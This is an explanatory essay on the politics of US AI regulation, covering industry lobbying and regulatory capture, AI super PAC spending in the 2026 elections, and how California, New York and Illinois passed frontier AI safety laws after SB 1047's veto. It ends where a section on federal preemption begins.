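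Citation counts are an imperfect measure of information, though. A developer describing its own test results or engineering costs may have nothing to cite, and those facts could be the ones an agency most needs. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, which found that they valued data and technical recommendations. Their study therefore shows that businesses document their claims less, but it doesn't establish that regulators get less information from them.

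Its title also describes civil society more favourably than the data support. An "honest broker", in the political scientist Roger Pielke's terms, is an expert who widens a decision-maker's range of options, while an "issue advocate" argues for one of them. Tran and colleagues classed civil society organisations as honest brokers because the organisations cited many kinds of source. But the data don't record what the comments recommended, and a campaign group can cite research, statutes and news reports in support of a single demand.

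Tran and colleagues could not test whether comments change rules because many of the proposals have not led to regulation. Research on other subjects is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that agencies respond to comments, and respond more to those from business than to others. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules and found that the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment. Agencies often mention comments they reject, especially those from well-funded groups, to protect themselves in court.

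### Influence and capture

A company can get the rule it wanted even if its lobbying didn't change the outcome. Suppose a committee adopts a company's amendment by 14 votes to 8. If 13 of those members already agreed with the company before the lobbying began, lobbying changed only one vote, and the amendment would have passed without it.

Nvidia, which had lobbied on the semiconductor trade, recently got a favourable outcome. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* reported that lawmakers dropped limits on chip sales to China from the defence bill for fiscal 2026 and that the Trump administration approved sales. But an administration willing to approve the sales had its own reasons to oppose the limits, so the outcome alone doesn't show how much Nvidia's lobbying contributed.

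Lobbying can affect legislation without changing legislators' opinions. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by doing research and drafting that the legislators' offices have no time for. This help can produce amendments that nobody would otherwise have written. It may be the most common form of influence on AI bills, and voting records would not reveal it.

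Regulatory capture is a stronger charge than influence. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), define capture as an industry intentionally and repeatedly directing regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Proving it means establishing what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it, and that the industry caused the move. Carpenter warns that a rule matching an industry's preferences is not enough to prove capture.

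People who worry about capture of AI policy fear opposite results. Dickinson fears that large companies will shape new laws in their own favour. Carney (2026), in the conservative column *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, even argues that the companies don't need to capture the rules because they created them. Many on the other side think a captured government would adopt weak rules or none. If both a strict law and no law count as evidence of capture, the term explains very little. A claim of capture can be tested once someone identifies the provision, who asked for it and who gains from it. For example, an expensive licence with no exemption for small developers would fit Dickinson's fear.

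The best-known study of the subject asked experts what they had seen. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals at the expense of others. They most often mentioned these channels of industry influence:

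| Channel | What it means | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research through funding and access | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling which facts reach officials | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to prestigious companies and experts | 7 |
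| Media capture | Influencing how journalists cover AI | 7 |

These numbers count the experts who raised each channel but don't measure how much it changed policy. The sample of 17 is small, and asking people about capture prompts them to give examples of it. The experts also spoke before any American state had enacted a frontier safety law. Their fear of no regulation fits Congress well. It fits California, New York and Illinois less well, though lobbying can weaken a law that still passes.

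Later research has directly tested the idea that companies influence officials by overwhelming them with technical evidence, and the comments that Tran and colleagues collected support it only weakly. Agenda-setting is harder to test because it keeps some proposals from ever reaching a docket or a committee.

### Can safety work weaken oversight?

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge describe a form of agenda-setting in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025). They argue that there are two ways companies can use technologies presented as protecting the public to avoid or redirect regulation.

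Some technologies may take an activity outside the scope of an existing law. In federated learning, for example, a model trains on data that stays on users' devices. A company can then argue that some privacy duties don't apply because it never collected the data, even though it still gains commercially from what the model learned.

Other practices may influence laws that don't exist yet. Yew and Judge count evaluations, alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as its developer intends) and open-source releases among these practices. For example, if developers design the tests for dangerous abilities, run them and decide what counts as a pass, legislators may come to treat those tests as the natural form of oversight. The law would then adopt standards that the industry controls, or leave them voluntary.

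The voluntary White House accord fits their account, and so does Britain's reliance on developers' cooperation.

Defenders of safety research can answer that voluntary practices have also made binding laws easier to write. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, when no law required them, and California later required large developers to publish and follow such frameworks. Regulators also can't require a test that nobody has invented. And a technique that helps a company politically may still reduce the danger.

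California's law gives both sides something. It turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty, contrary to what one would expect from Yew and Judge. But it left developers to write much of their own frameworks, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as a catastrophic risk. A company that sets a high threshold can comply while doing little, unless someone outside the company has the authority to reject its framework.

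## Did election spending change who makes AI law?

Unlike lobbying, election spending can change who holds office. It can also make legislators afraid of losing their seats. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in 2026, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). The best-known contests give little sign that this money replaced supporters of regulation with opponents, or the reverse. Its effect on legislators' willingness to sponsor bills is harder to measure.

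### The Fairshake model

The strategy came from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 its super PAC network, Fairshake, built a very large fund, spent some of it on allies and possible allies in both parties, and used much of the rest to punish candidates who wanted stricter rules (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Fairshake wanted other politicians to see the punishment and leave the subject alone.

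Crypto super PACs spent $40.1 million on the race of Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio and a critic of crypto. Brown lost, and Fairshake claimed the credit. The super PACs also spent about $10 million on each of two Democrats, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, to help them win Senate seats. Fortune (2024) noted that the advertisements in the crucial races avoided mentioning crypto. The strategy therefore did not depend on voters agreeing with the industry. Congress later passed a law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. A CNBC article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu presents the law as a result of the spending, though President Trump also wanted it.

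The crypto industry's election strategy did much worse in 2026. Crypto groups spent $64 million to stop Brown from returning to the Senate, but Brown won. A month earlier, the industry's main bill had fallen far short of the 60 Senate votes it needed (White, *The Clarity Act collapses*, 2026). Crypto lobbyists are now trying to repair relations with Democrats but are meeting resentment, according to Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026).

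Fairshake could still advertise a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races. Winning only half of the competitive races would have given it an overall success rate of about 90%. A super PAC's win rate therefore mostly reflects how many safe candidates it chose to support.

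### The networks and their donors

Leading the Future, which wants one light federal law in place of state laws, launched in August 2025 hoping to repeat Fairshake's success, Fortune (2025) reported. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. The filings list the Brockmans, not OpenAI, as the donors.

The lead committee passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. In mid-October, a fourth committee, Building the Future, began running ads supporting candidates who favour data centres. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in White's spending tracker, shows that the network's super PACs raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million in 50 races.

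The network itself claimed a much larger sum. By April it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). One affiliate, Build American AI, is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. NOTUS explains that such a group can run advertisements that criticise a candidate on AI and, if it avoids phrases such as "vote against", it only has to report its total fundraising once a year.

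Public First was founded to oppose Leading the Future and wants stronger safeguards. It also has an arm for each party: Jobs and Democracy PAC, led by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, and Defending Our Values, led by former Republican congressman Chris Stewart. Their parent, the nonprofit Public First Action, said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Baeza Garcia's *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (2026) reported that the nonprofit started a $15 million project in July to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives.

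Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent heavily, according to WYSU (2026). It barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. Even with that condition, the gift can free other donations for campaigning. Citation Needed's *Public First* shows that Amodei also gave $1 million to the super PACs and that five other Anthropic employees together gave about $2.2 million.

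In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White said the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". But the Guardrails Alliance's largest donor works at OpenAI, so the donors don't divide entirely along company lines.

Three smaller groups also took part:

- The Guardrails Alliance launched in June with $5 million from technology workers, unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). It supports regulation.
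- Tomorrow Together is a Democratic group that also supports regulation. In October it bought $2.5 million of advertisements against two Republican senators, Gold (2026), in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*, reported.
- Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that supported Republican Senate candidates. Its advertisement in Kansas promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit".

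### How much they spent

Published totals differ because they cover different groups, elections and dates.

| Amount | What it counts | Up to |
|---|---|---|
| $29 million | Direct spending on candidates by pro-industry groups | Late October |
| $55.5 million | Spending by AI super PACs in federal races | Mid-August |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs in federal races | 3 November |
| $107 million | Money that AI super PACs had raised | Mid-August |
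| $112 million | General-election spending by AI and crypto super PACs together | 3 November |
| $250 million | All federal spending by AI and crypto super PACs together | 3 November |

The $29 million comes from *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026), both August figures come from *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026), and the $112 million comes from *Election results* (White). The $79 million is the best figure for AI spending on congressional elections, but it leaves out nonprofits' issue advertising and all state races.

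The state money may be larger than the federal money. Meta put $45 million into one super PAC to fight state AI bills and was putting $65 million into two others, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). If the two sums don't overlap, Meta alone committed $110 million. Much less had gone into state races by mid-August, when Jenkins reported just over $20 million of AI money, mostly from Meta and Google.

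White also found that $50.2 million of the $79 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. The difference doesn't show that the AI industry prefers Democrats, because about $21 million of the Democratic share went into one primary, in a district that a Democrat was almost certain to win.

### The primary in New York's 12th District

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the state's RAISE Act. When he ran for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up, Leading the Future made his campaign its main target. *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026) reported that the industry had spent more than $2.4 million against him by early April.

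Leading the Future eventually spent more than $8.1 million. Public First spent about $15 million to support Bores, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). White's tracker lists $13.2 million for Public First, which fits Sledge's total of $21.3 million for the two networks. Outside groups spent over $40 million in total, making the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle, so AI money was only about half of outside spending.

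On 23 June Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another Democratic member of the Assembly. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned on AI safety and supported a moratorium on building data centres.

Bores lost, so if Leading the Future wanted to keep him out of Congress, it got that result while spending much less than Public First. It did not get a representative who favoured light regulation, if that was its aim, because both Bores and the winner supported the RAISE Act.

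The result also can't show whether the attacks hurt Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which supports regulation, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. He may be partly right, because the attacks gave a little-known legislator national attention. But candidates often rise in the polls as voters learn who they are, and Public First was paying for a lot of favourable advertising. Without a similar contest in which nobody spent this money, its effect can't be separated from the candidates' own strengths.

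Results in other primaries were mixed. Shaw found that AI industry groups had won nearly all the races they had entered by April. But Brown (2026), in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*, reported that the two industries mostly lost in Illinois. More than half of the money spent there went to crypto's failed $10.3 million campaign against Juliana Stratton, so that defeat is weak evidence about AI groups in particular.

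### The general election

After the New York primary, Leading the Future, the largest network, became much more cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races, although it had $34 million in cash. It ultimately spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

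White found that 72% of the money went to competitive contests, which seems to contradict this. But that figure combines AI and crypto spending and includes primaries, and crypto spending in Ohio alone made up more than a quarter of the total.

The table shows the main contested races in which AI groups took a side. The amounts cover the whole election cycle, so they include some money from primaries.

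| Network | Its side won | Its side lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | For Jared Moskowitz (D), Florida 25th, $260,000 | For Darline Graham (R), South Carolina Senate, $4.8 million; Aaron Flint (R), Montana 1st, $590,000; Laurie Buckhout (R), North Carolina 1st, $509,000 |
| Public First | For Pete Ricketts (R), Nebraska Senate, $274,000; against Gabe Evans (R), Colorado 8th, $600,000 | For Scott Singer (R), Florida 25th, $857,000; Rhett Marques (R), Alabama 2nd, $960,000 |
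| Guardrails Alliance | Against Buckhout (R), North Carolina 1st, $612,000 | None |
| Tomorrow Together | Against Jon Husted (R), Ohio Senate, and Roger Marshall (R), Kansas Senate, $2.5 million together | None |
| Alliance for a Better Future | None | For Republicans in the Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas Senate races, about $2 million together |

Most of these results come from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) and from Sataua. Stan reported that Public First called the election "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, although two Republicans it backed also lost. In Florida, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First.

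### Did the money change the results?

Party explains these results better than AI policy does. In the table, AI groups took the Republican side ten times and lost nine, and took the Democratic side five times and won all five. Predicting a Republican loss every time would have been correct in 14 of the 15 cases.

The groups' choice of candidates also makes the results misleading. A group that backs safe candidates will have a higher success rate even if its money does nothing. Supporting allies who are already likely to lose lowers the rate, even if the money helps them. Graham may have attracted so much money because the race was close.

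The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested campaign effects more directly in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). They combined 49 field experiments, including nine of their own, in which campaigns contacted some randomly chosen voters and left others alone. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Most voters already know which party they prefer, and an advertisement rarely changes that.

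Graham lost by 4.4 percentage points. To reverse the result, the advertisements would have had to move about 2.2% of voters from Annie Andrews, the Democratic winner, to Graham. Kalla and Broockman's findings give little reason to expect such a shift.

But most of those experiments tested visits, phone calls and mail, while super PACs buy a lot of television and online advertising. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw found in 2022 that television advertising had larger effects in elections for Congress and state offices than in presidential elections. AI groups may therefore have moved some votes, but probably too few to overcome a strong national swing.

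The spending could also have hurt Graham, whom Andrews called "Data Center Darline". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) linked anger over data centres to Democratic victories. But Democrats also won Senate races in Iowa and Texas, where there was little or no AI money, so Graham might have lost even without the industry's help.

Money has a better chance of changing a primary than a general election because the candidates all belong to the same party, voters know less about them, and fewer people vote. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade voters in primaries. American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a lawyer who won the Republican nomination for an open seat in Texas, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). That is a small sum for a possible ally in Congress. But Buckhout and Marques both won primaries with AI money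 behind them and then lost in November.

### Would legislators be afraid to sponsor a bill?

Super PACs can influence AI law without changing any election result. Some legislators who expect an attack may never introduce a bill, leaving no record of what they would have proposed. In *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, Wilkins quotes a warning that in many cases "it is going to be easier to say nothing".

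A fund of $100 million could pay for about 12 attacks on the scale of the one against Bores. Suppose 60 legislators support a bill, the network attacks 12 of them at random, and an attack lowers a legislator's chance of re-election by ten percentage points. Each supporter has a one-in-five chance of being attacked, so the expected loss is two points. If the network always attacks the lead sponsor, that person's expected loss is ten points. Attacking one legislator to warn others is therefore more likely to discourage them from leading on an issue than from voting for somebody else's bill.

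Public First's spending may weaken the threat, because a sponsor who expects $13 million of help has less reason to fear an $8 million attack. But the $13 million was more than half of Public First's $23.3 million in tracked spending, so the network could not afford to defend many legislators on the same scale.

Some legislators were not deterred. Illinois passed its frontier law after Leading the Future had launched, and members of Congress introduced stronger bills after Bores lost. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate race after resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and campaigning against AI super PAC money. These cases show that the threat of election spending didn't silence everyone, but they can't show how many others stayed quiet. A better test would compare similar legislators before and after August 2025, to see whether those most vulnerable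 in a primary became less likely to sponsor AI bills.

Accepting the industry's help has become riskier too. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* describes a campaign by more than 50 groups asking politicians to reject Leading the Future's money. Super PACs act independently, so candidates can't stop them from buying advertisements, but they can publicly disown the advertisements.

Fear of the networks probably fell after November. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns like the one in New York. Primaries for the next Congress are less than two years away.

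## Why did states pass AI safety laws after California's first attempt failed?

The industry's super PAC targeted Alex Bores because he had helped pass a frontier AI law in New York. California had enacted its own less than three months earlier, and Illinois followed in July 2026. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, the first such bill to reach any governor, in September 2024. The later laws require less of developers than SB 1047 would have, and none of them forbids the release of a dangerous model. But governors and companies had also changed their positions by then, so it is hard to say how much the weaker requirements alone helped the laws pass.

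### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The largest developers had already promised the White House and other governments that they would test their models for severe risks, and Wiener wanted to make such promises binding. His office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* called the bill a "light touch, commonsense measure".

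SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), called these duties "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to do much of what the bill required.

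The legislature passed the bill easily. The votes below come from FastDemocracy's record of the bill's progress, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

| Vote in 2024 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, 21 May | 32 | 1 |
| Assembly, 28 August | 48 | 16 |
| Senate, on the amended bill, 29 August | 30 | 9 |

Senate opposition grew over the summer even though Wiener had weakened the bill in the meantime. Support fell by only two votes, but six more senators voted in August than in May. The Assembly vote mattered more, because overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members, and the bill was six Assembly votes short.

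The bill divided groups that usually agree about technology. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported it, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it. CalMatters (2024) reported that Elon Musk also supported it. Its sponsors were two AI safety groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice (now Encode AI), and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic power. Opponents included Meta, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, the state's Chamber of Commerce, and the industry groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress.

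Democrats were split too. Democrats in Sacramento cast most of the votes for the bill, but eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. One of the eight, Zoe Lofgren, wanted Congress to handle the issue. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also publicly opposed the bill.

Kohler and Klaus (2024) summarise the arguments over the bill in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*. Opponents thought the bill rested on alarmist fantasies, would damage open-source development, and would intrude on the federal government's responsibility for national security. Supporters answered that negligence law already required developers to take reasonable care, and that the bill mostly spelled out what this meant for a frontier model.

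On 15 August, Wiener announced amendments that answered some of these objections. Anthropic had asked for the bill to focus on punishing developers that caused a catastrophe and to drop enforcement before any harm occurred, according to Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Wiener removed most of the attorney general's power to sue over negligent practices before a disaster. He also removed a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and the penalty of perjury for false statements to it. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe.

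The bill still had some force. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* show that the final text kept the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It also kept annual outside audits and moved their start from 2028 to 2026.

Later that month Amodei cautiously supported the amended bill in a letter to Newsom, writing that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Russell Wald of Stanford's AI institute called the changes "more about optics than substance". The early drafts had probably done lasting damage. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, had claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, a claim Wiener called "categorically false". Kohler and Klaus think that the perjury clause and some unfamiliar legal language helped make the bill controversial.

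### Why did Newsom veto it?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that acting without Congress "may well be warranted". His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest models. Smaller ones might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on enough evidence about what AI systems could do.

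Many of the bill's supporters did not believe him. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, argued that a bill covering more models would have been even more likely to be vetoed. He found only one commentator, Dean Ball, who took any of the veto message at face value.

Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 in 2025 supports this doubt. Like the bill he vetoed in 2024, SB 53 focuses on the largest models, and its rules depend no more on where people use them. If his objections to those two features had decided the veto, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. His request for better evidence is a more plausible reason, because an expert report came before the second bill.

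Critics of the veto most often blame industry pressure. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion article, notes that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist, and that Ron Conway, an investor and major Democratic donor, reportedly worked hard against the bill. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* attributes the pressure mainly to companies' fear of liability for harm. These facts show that opponents had good access to the governor, but not that it changed his decision. Supporters of the bill, including Hollywood celebrities, were also lobbying him.

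Newsom may also have been thinking of a run for president, although Kamala Harris was the Democratic candidate at the time and any campaign of his was years away. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, suggested to KQED's *California Blinks* that a veto may have looked safer to officials who could not judge the technical claims and heard many people in the industry call the bill dangerous. This is compatible with the lobbying explanation, since lobbyists can win by making a politician unsure. Separating the two would require Newsom's private reasoning, which nobody outside his office has.

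### From SB 1047 to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Fei-Fei Li, former state supreme court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and UC Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes would help California develop guardrails for AI. Li was a prominent opponent of SB 1047, so her involvement made it harder for the industry to dismiss what the group produced as the work of campaigners.

Wiener introduced SB 53 in early 2025, while the group was still working. Its final report, published in June, called for "targeted interventions" that weighed AI's benefits against its harms. Wiener then changed the bill to match the recommendations more closely (Lima-Strong, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law*, 2025). A briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), describes SB 53 as a "pared-back successor" to the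 vetoed bill.

| Provision | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No |
| Identity checks on buyers of large-scale computing | Yes | No |

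Wiener kept the parts that let the public and the state learn what developers were doing, and dropped those that let the state judge whether a model was safe enough. The new bill also applied its strictest requirements only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which addressed the complaint that SB 1047 would hurt start-ups.

AI companies softened their positions. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it became law. After Newsom signed it, Meta called it "a positive step" and OpenAI welcomed a path towards "harmonization with the federal government", though neither had campaigned for it. But their trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), had both asked Newsom for another veto. Andreessen Horowitz still objected that the state was regulating how companies develop AI.

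The governor's role also changed. In 2024, Wiener complained that Newsom's office had not engaged with him while SB 1047 was moving through the legislature. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

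This outcome was better than some supporters of regulation had expected. In *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*, Leicht had warned that opponents would be better organised next time and that the veto had discredited thresholds based on computing power. Opponents did become better organised, with the launch of Leading the Future in August 2025, but California, New York and Illinois all still used computing power to define the models their laws cover.

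### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill than SB 53 in June 2025. Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes had included a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much like the one in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul waited until December, then proposed replacing almost the whole text with that of SB 53, California's new law.

Hochul had leverage because the bill would die if she did not sign it by the end of the year. The sponsors could not accept her first proposal, and talks seemed stuck for a while. According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Hochul signed the bill on 19 December in exchange for legislators' agreement to rewrite it the following year on the terms the two sides had negotiated.

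The sponsors lost the ban on unsafe releases. They also lost a test based on how much developers spent on computing, which would have covered those with large investments but little revenue, including some in China. The maximum fines fell to a tenth of what the legislature had approved.

But New York's law went further than California's in several ways. Developers have less time to report a serious incident and must report it once they reasonably believe it has happened. Their safety plans must explain in detail how they "handle" risks, while California's law requires them to describe how they "approach" risks. New York also created an office to oversee the law. Bores said the result proved that California's SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

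Hochul signed New York's AI safety bill about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted. She presented the law as an answer to federal neglect.

### Illinois's SB 315

Of the three states, Illinois passed its bill most easily. The House approved SB 315 unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing, Dougherty reported. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee that the company still preferred federal leadership but thought matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could set a national direction.

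Illinois also restored a requirement that Wiener had given up, an annual audit by an outside body. TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill for similar reasons, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Legislators kept the audit but set it to start in 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect, to give everyone time to prepare.

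The audit checks only whether a developer has followed its own safety plan, which may be a poor one. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, acknowledged that a company could pass the audit and still release something risky.

### What differed between the failure and the successes

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unsafe release | Yes | No | Passed, but given up in the deal with the governor | No |
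| Leading developers | Anthropic cautiously for; OpenAI and Meta against | Anthropic for; OpenAI and Meta mild | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final deal | OpenAI and Anthropic for |
| Industry trade groups | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Governor | Little contact with the sponsor | Helped to refine the bill | Rewrote the bill | Supported it |
| Prior expert report | No | Yes | Indirectly, through California's text | Indirectly, through the earlier laws |
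| Federal threat to state laws | Minor | Failed attempt in Congress | Trump's order | Trump's order and new bills in Congress |
| Result | Veto | Law | Law | Law |

The three bills that became law differed from the one that failed in ways that fit the results. They were narrower, they met less resistance from OpenAI and Meta, and the governor took part in the drafting or supported the outcome. The first to become law could also build on an expert report. Neither trade group opposition nor legislative support can explain why only one bill failed, because trade groups opposed all four and all four passed both chambers. Anthropic's backing was not enough either, since the failed bill had it in 2024.

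The threat of federal preemption is another possible explanation. A governor may have wanted to act before the federal government blocked state laws. Companies may have accepted mild state laws because they hoped Congress would copy them and then override anything stricter. The threat could also have deterred legislators, but it plainly did not in these three states.

Four bills are too few to show which of these differences mattered. Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, and the bills cover only a few of them. Nearly everything also changed at once between 2024 and 2025. The three bills that passed are not independent cases, because New York borrowed California's text and Illinois borrowed from both. SB 1047 may have helped cause the later laws, since Newsom set up the expert group in response to it. AI models had also become more capable, which could have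 made any bill easier to pass.

New York is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because Governor Hochul dealt with a broad and a narrow version of the same bill within six months and accepted only the narrow one. This is fairly good evidence that the bill's content mattered to her. But she changed the release ban, the coverage and the fines together, so we can't tell which of them she would have accepted. We would learn more from a governor signing a law with a release ban, or vetoing one that only required transparency, than from another law like the one Hochul accepted.

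### Progress or a low bar?

Supporters of the compromise can say that it produced the first binding American rules for frontier developers, whereas SB 1047 produced none. Companies now face penalties for ignoring safety plans they could once abandon at will. New York built on California's law by adding faster reports and a dedicated office, and Illinois then added annual audits. In September 2026 Newsom signed two further bills that set out a framework for independent audits of AI systems, so California has begun to return to an idea it dropped. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, called the first two laws "the starting point".

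Critics can answer that the companies stopped resisting because the laws required little beyond the safety frameworks that some of them already published. NYU Stern's centre found that some developers' frameworks are too vague for any auditor to check, with promises that a company "may" consult outside experts. A developer can also write its own commitments and pass an audit against them without becoming any safer.

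Both descriptions are accurate, and SB 1047's supporters had promoted it as a bill that developers could easily comply with. The larger loss was its ban on unsafe releases, which would have applied even when a company had followed its own plan. Neither Newsom in 2024 nor Hochul in 2025 accepted such a ban, so supporters probably could not have won it from either governor at the time. They might still have won more than they got in SB 53. Hochul treated California's text as her best offer, but the New York sponsors refused it and got better terms.

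## Why has Congress neither overridden state AI laws nor replaced them?

Congress could override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with a single statute. In May 2025, before any of the three laws existed, Republican leaders began trying to stop states from regulating AI, and every attempt has failed. Attempts to replace state laws with federal rules have also failed, mostly because the two sides can't agree on how strong the federal rules must be to make up for what the states would lose.

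### The 2025 moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. The bill contained a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had not known about the ban and would have voted against the bill if she had.

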